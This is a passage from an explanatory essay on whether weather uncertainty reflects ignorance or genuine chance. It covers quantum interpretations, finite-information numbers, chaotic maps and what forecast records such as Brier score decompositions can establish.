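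In collapse theories, the state changes at random into one of the alternatives, so the weather involves real chance. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position and moves deterministically. Probabilities come from ignorance of the exact positions, much as Laplace supposed. In the many-worlds interpretation, the complete quantum state also evolves deterministically, and both weather patterns occur, each with its own observers. A forecaster who knew the complete state still could not say which pattern "I" will see, and philosophers disagree about whether this counts as uncertainty.

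All three give the same probabilities for rain to any accuracy a weather service could check, so weather records will not help to choose between them. Some collapse theories predict tiny extra effects, and laboratory experiments that look for these effects may eventually narrow the choice.

### Numbers without infinitely many digits

In *Physics without determinism* (2019), Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin argue that even classical physics is deterministic only because physicists describe the state with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. The digits of a typical real number follow no pattern, so writing it down would take infinite information. Del Santo and Gisin think no finite region of space can contain that much.

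One proposal is to replace real numbers with finite-information quantities. In binary, the first digits of such a quantity are definitely 0 or 1. Each later digit has only a propensity, a physical tendency to become 0 or 1, and beyond some point the two tendencies are equal. Digits acquire definite values as time passes.

The rule "double the number and drop the whole part" shows why this distinction matters for chaos. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the one that crosses the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011… and then 0.11…. After twenty steps, the digit that started in twenty-first place is first, and it determines whether the number is above or below one half. On the usual view, that digit had a value all along, but nobody knew it. If only the first twenty digits were definite at the start, the result after twenty steps was not yet determined.

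One difficulty is that a number's digits depend on how it is written. One third is 0.1 in base 3 but 0.010101… in binary, and changing from metres to feet changes the digits of a length. If digits become definite one at a time in nature, the process would seem to require a preferred unit and number base. Describing the quantity as a blurred range would be more natural, but it would give up the simple picture of definite and indefinite digits.

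The information argument is also open to challenge. A particle at an exact point does not obviously store the digits of its position the way a computer stores a file, since nobody could ever read them out. The best-known physical limits on information in a region come from combining quantum theory with gravity, so they are an odd basis for revising classical physics.

Del Santo and Gisin acknowledge that their proposal must also explain when and how a digit becomes definite. It might happen spontaneously, or when a measurement requires it. Collapse theories in quantum mechanics face a very similar problem, so the proposal brings into classical physics a difficulty it did not have before.

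They present the proposal as an alternative interpretation that fits the same observations, and that seems the right way to read it. It shows that the success of classical mechanics never proved determinism, because no measurement has tested more than a limited number of digits. For the same reason, no measurement supports the claim that the remaining digits are missing.

### What a forecast record can establish

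The most direct test of determinism would be to put the atmosphere into the same state twice and see whether the same weather followed. Nobody can do this, and waiting for a state to recur would take too long. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that matched over the whole Northern Hemisphere to within observational error.

Forecasters have long records of probabilities and outcomes, but reliable probabilities do not show whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. If it rains after 30 per cent of the forecasts that gave a 30 per cent chance, the same record could come from a deterministic atmosphere that forecasters know imperfectly or from one in which rain remains a matter of chance until the last moment.

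Better forecasts do provide some evidence. In the earlier example of a rainy town, climatology gave a 30 per cent chance every day, and the reliable ensemble gave 10 per cent on half the days and 50 per cent on the rest. If q is the ensemble's probability on a given day and p is its average, then

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04

The left side is climatology's Brier score, which measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only the long-run frequency. The ensemble removes 0.04 of it, about a fifth. That part must have been epistemic, because information available beforehand was enough to remove it. The epistemic part is at least this large, since a better forecast might remove more of the remaining 0.17.

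ECMWF's ensemble has gained lead time since 2001, which shows that some of the uncertainty in its older forecasts came from lack of knowledge. The twin experiments suggest that nearly perfect initial conditions would add several more days. On that evidence, most of today's uncertainty about large weather systems two or three days ahead comes from lack of knowledge, whether or not quantum events are truly random. Genuine chance could play a larger part in whether a particular shower forms later the same day, because errors at that scale grow much faster.

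When forecasts fail to improve, the failure is much harder to interpret. The outcome could be genuinely random, but poor instruments, a faulty model or the butterfly effect in a deterministic fluid would also keep forecasts from improving.

The map 4x(1 − x) is an extreme case. If a forecaster sees only whether x is above or below one half at each step, then for almost every starting value the record has exactly the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. Analysing past results would not help, so the best forecast would be 50 per cent every time. That forecast would be perfectly reliable, and decades of failure to improve on it would look like strong evidence of chance. But a single measurement of x to within a millionth would let the forecaster predict most of the next twenty results correctly.

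Each improvement in forecasting shows that some of the earlier uncertainty came from lack of knowledge, but genuine chance could still have effects smaller than the errors that remain.

Someone deciding whether to protect a warehouse does not need to distinguish lack of knowledge from chance, because the cost-loss rule requires only a reliable probability. The distinction matters more to a government deciding whether to pay for new satellites, because better observations can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Even then, it is more useful to know how much a given improvement in the observations would narrow the forecast, which experiments can estimate without settling whether the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.
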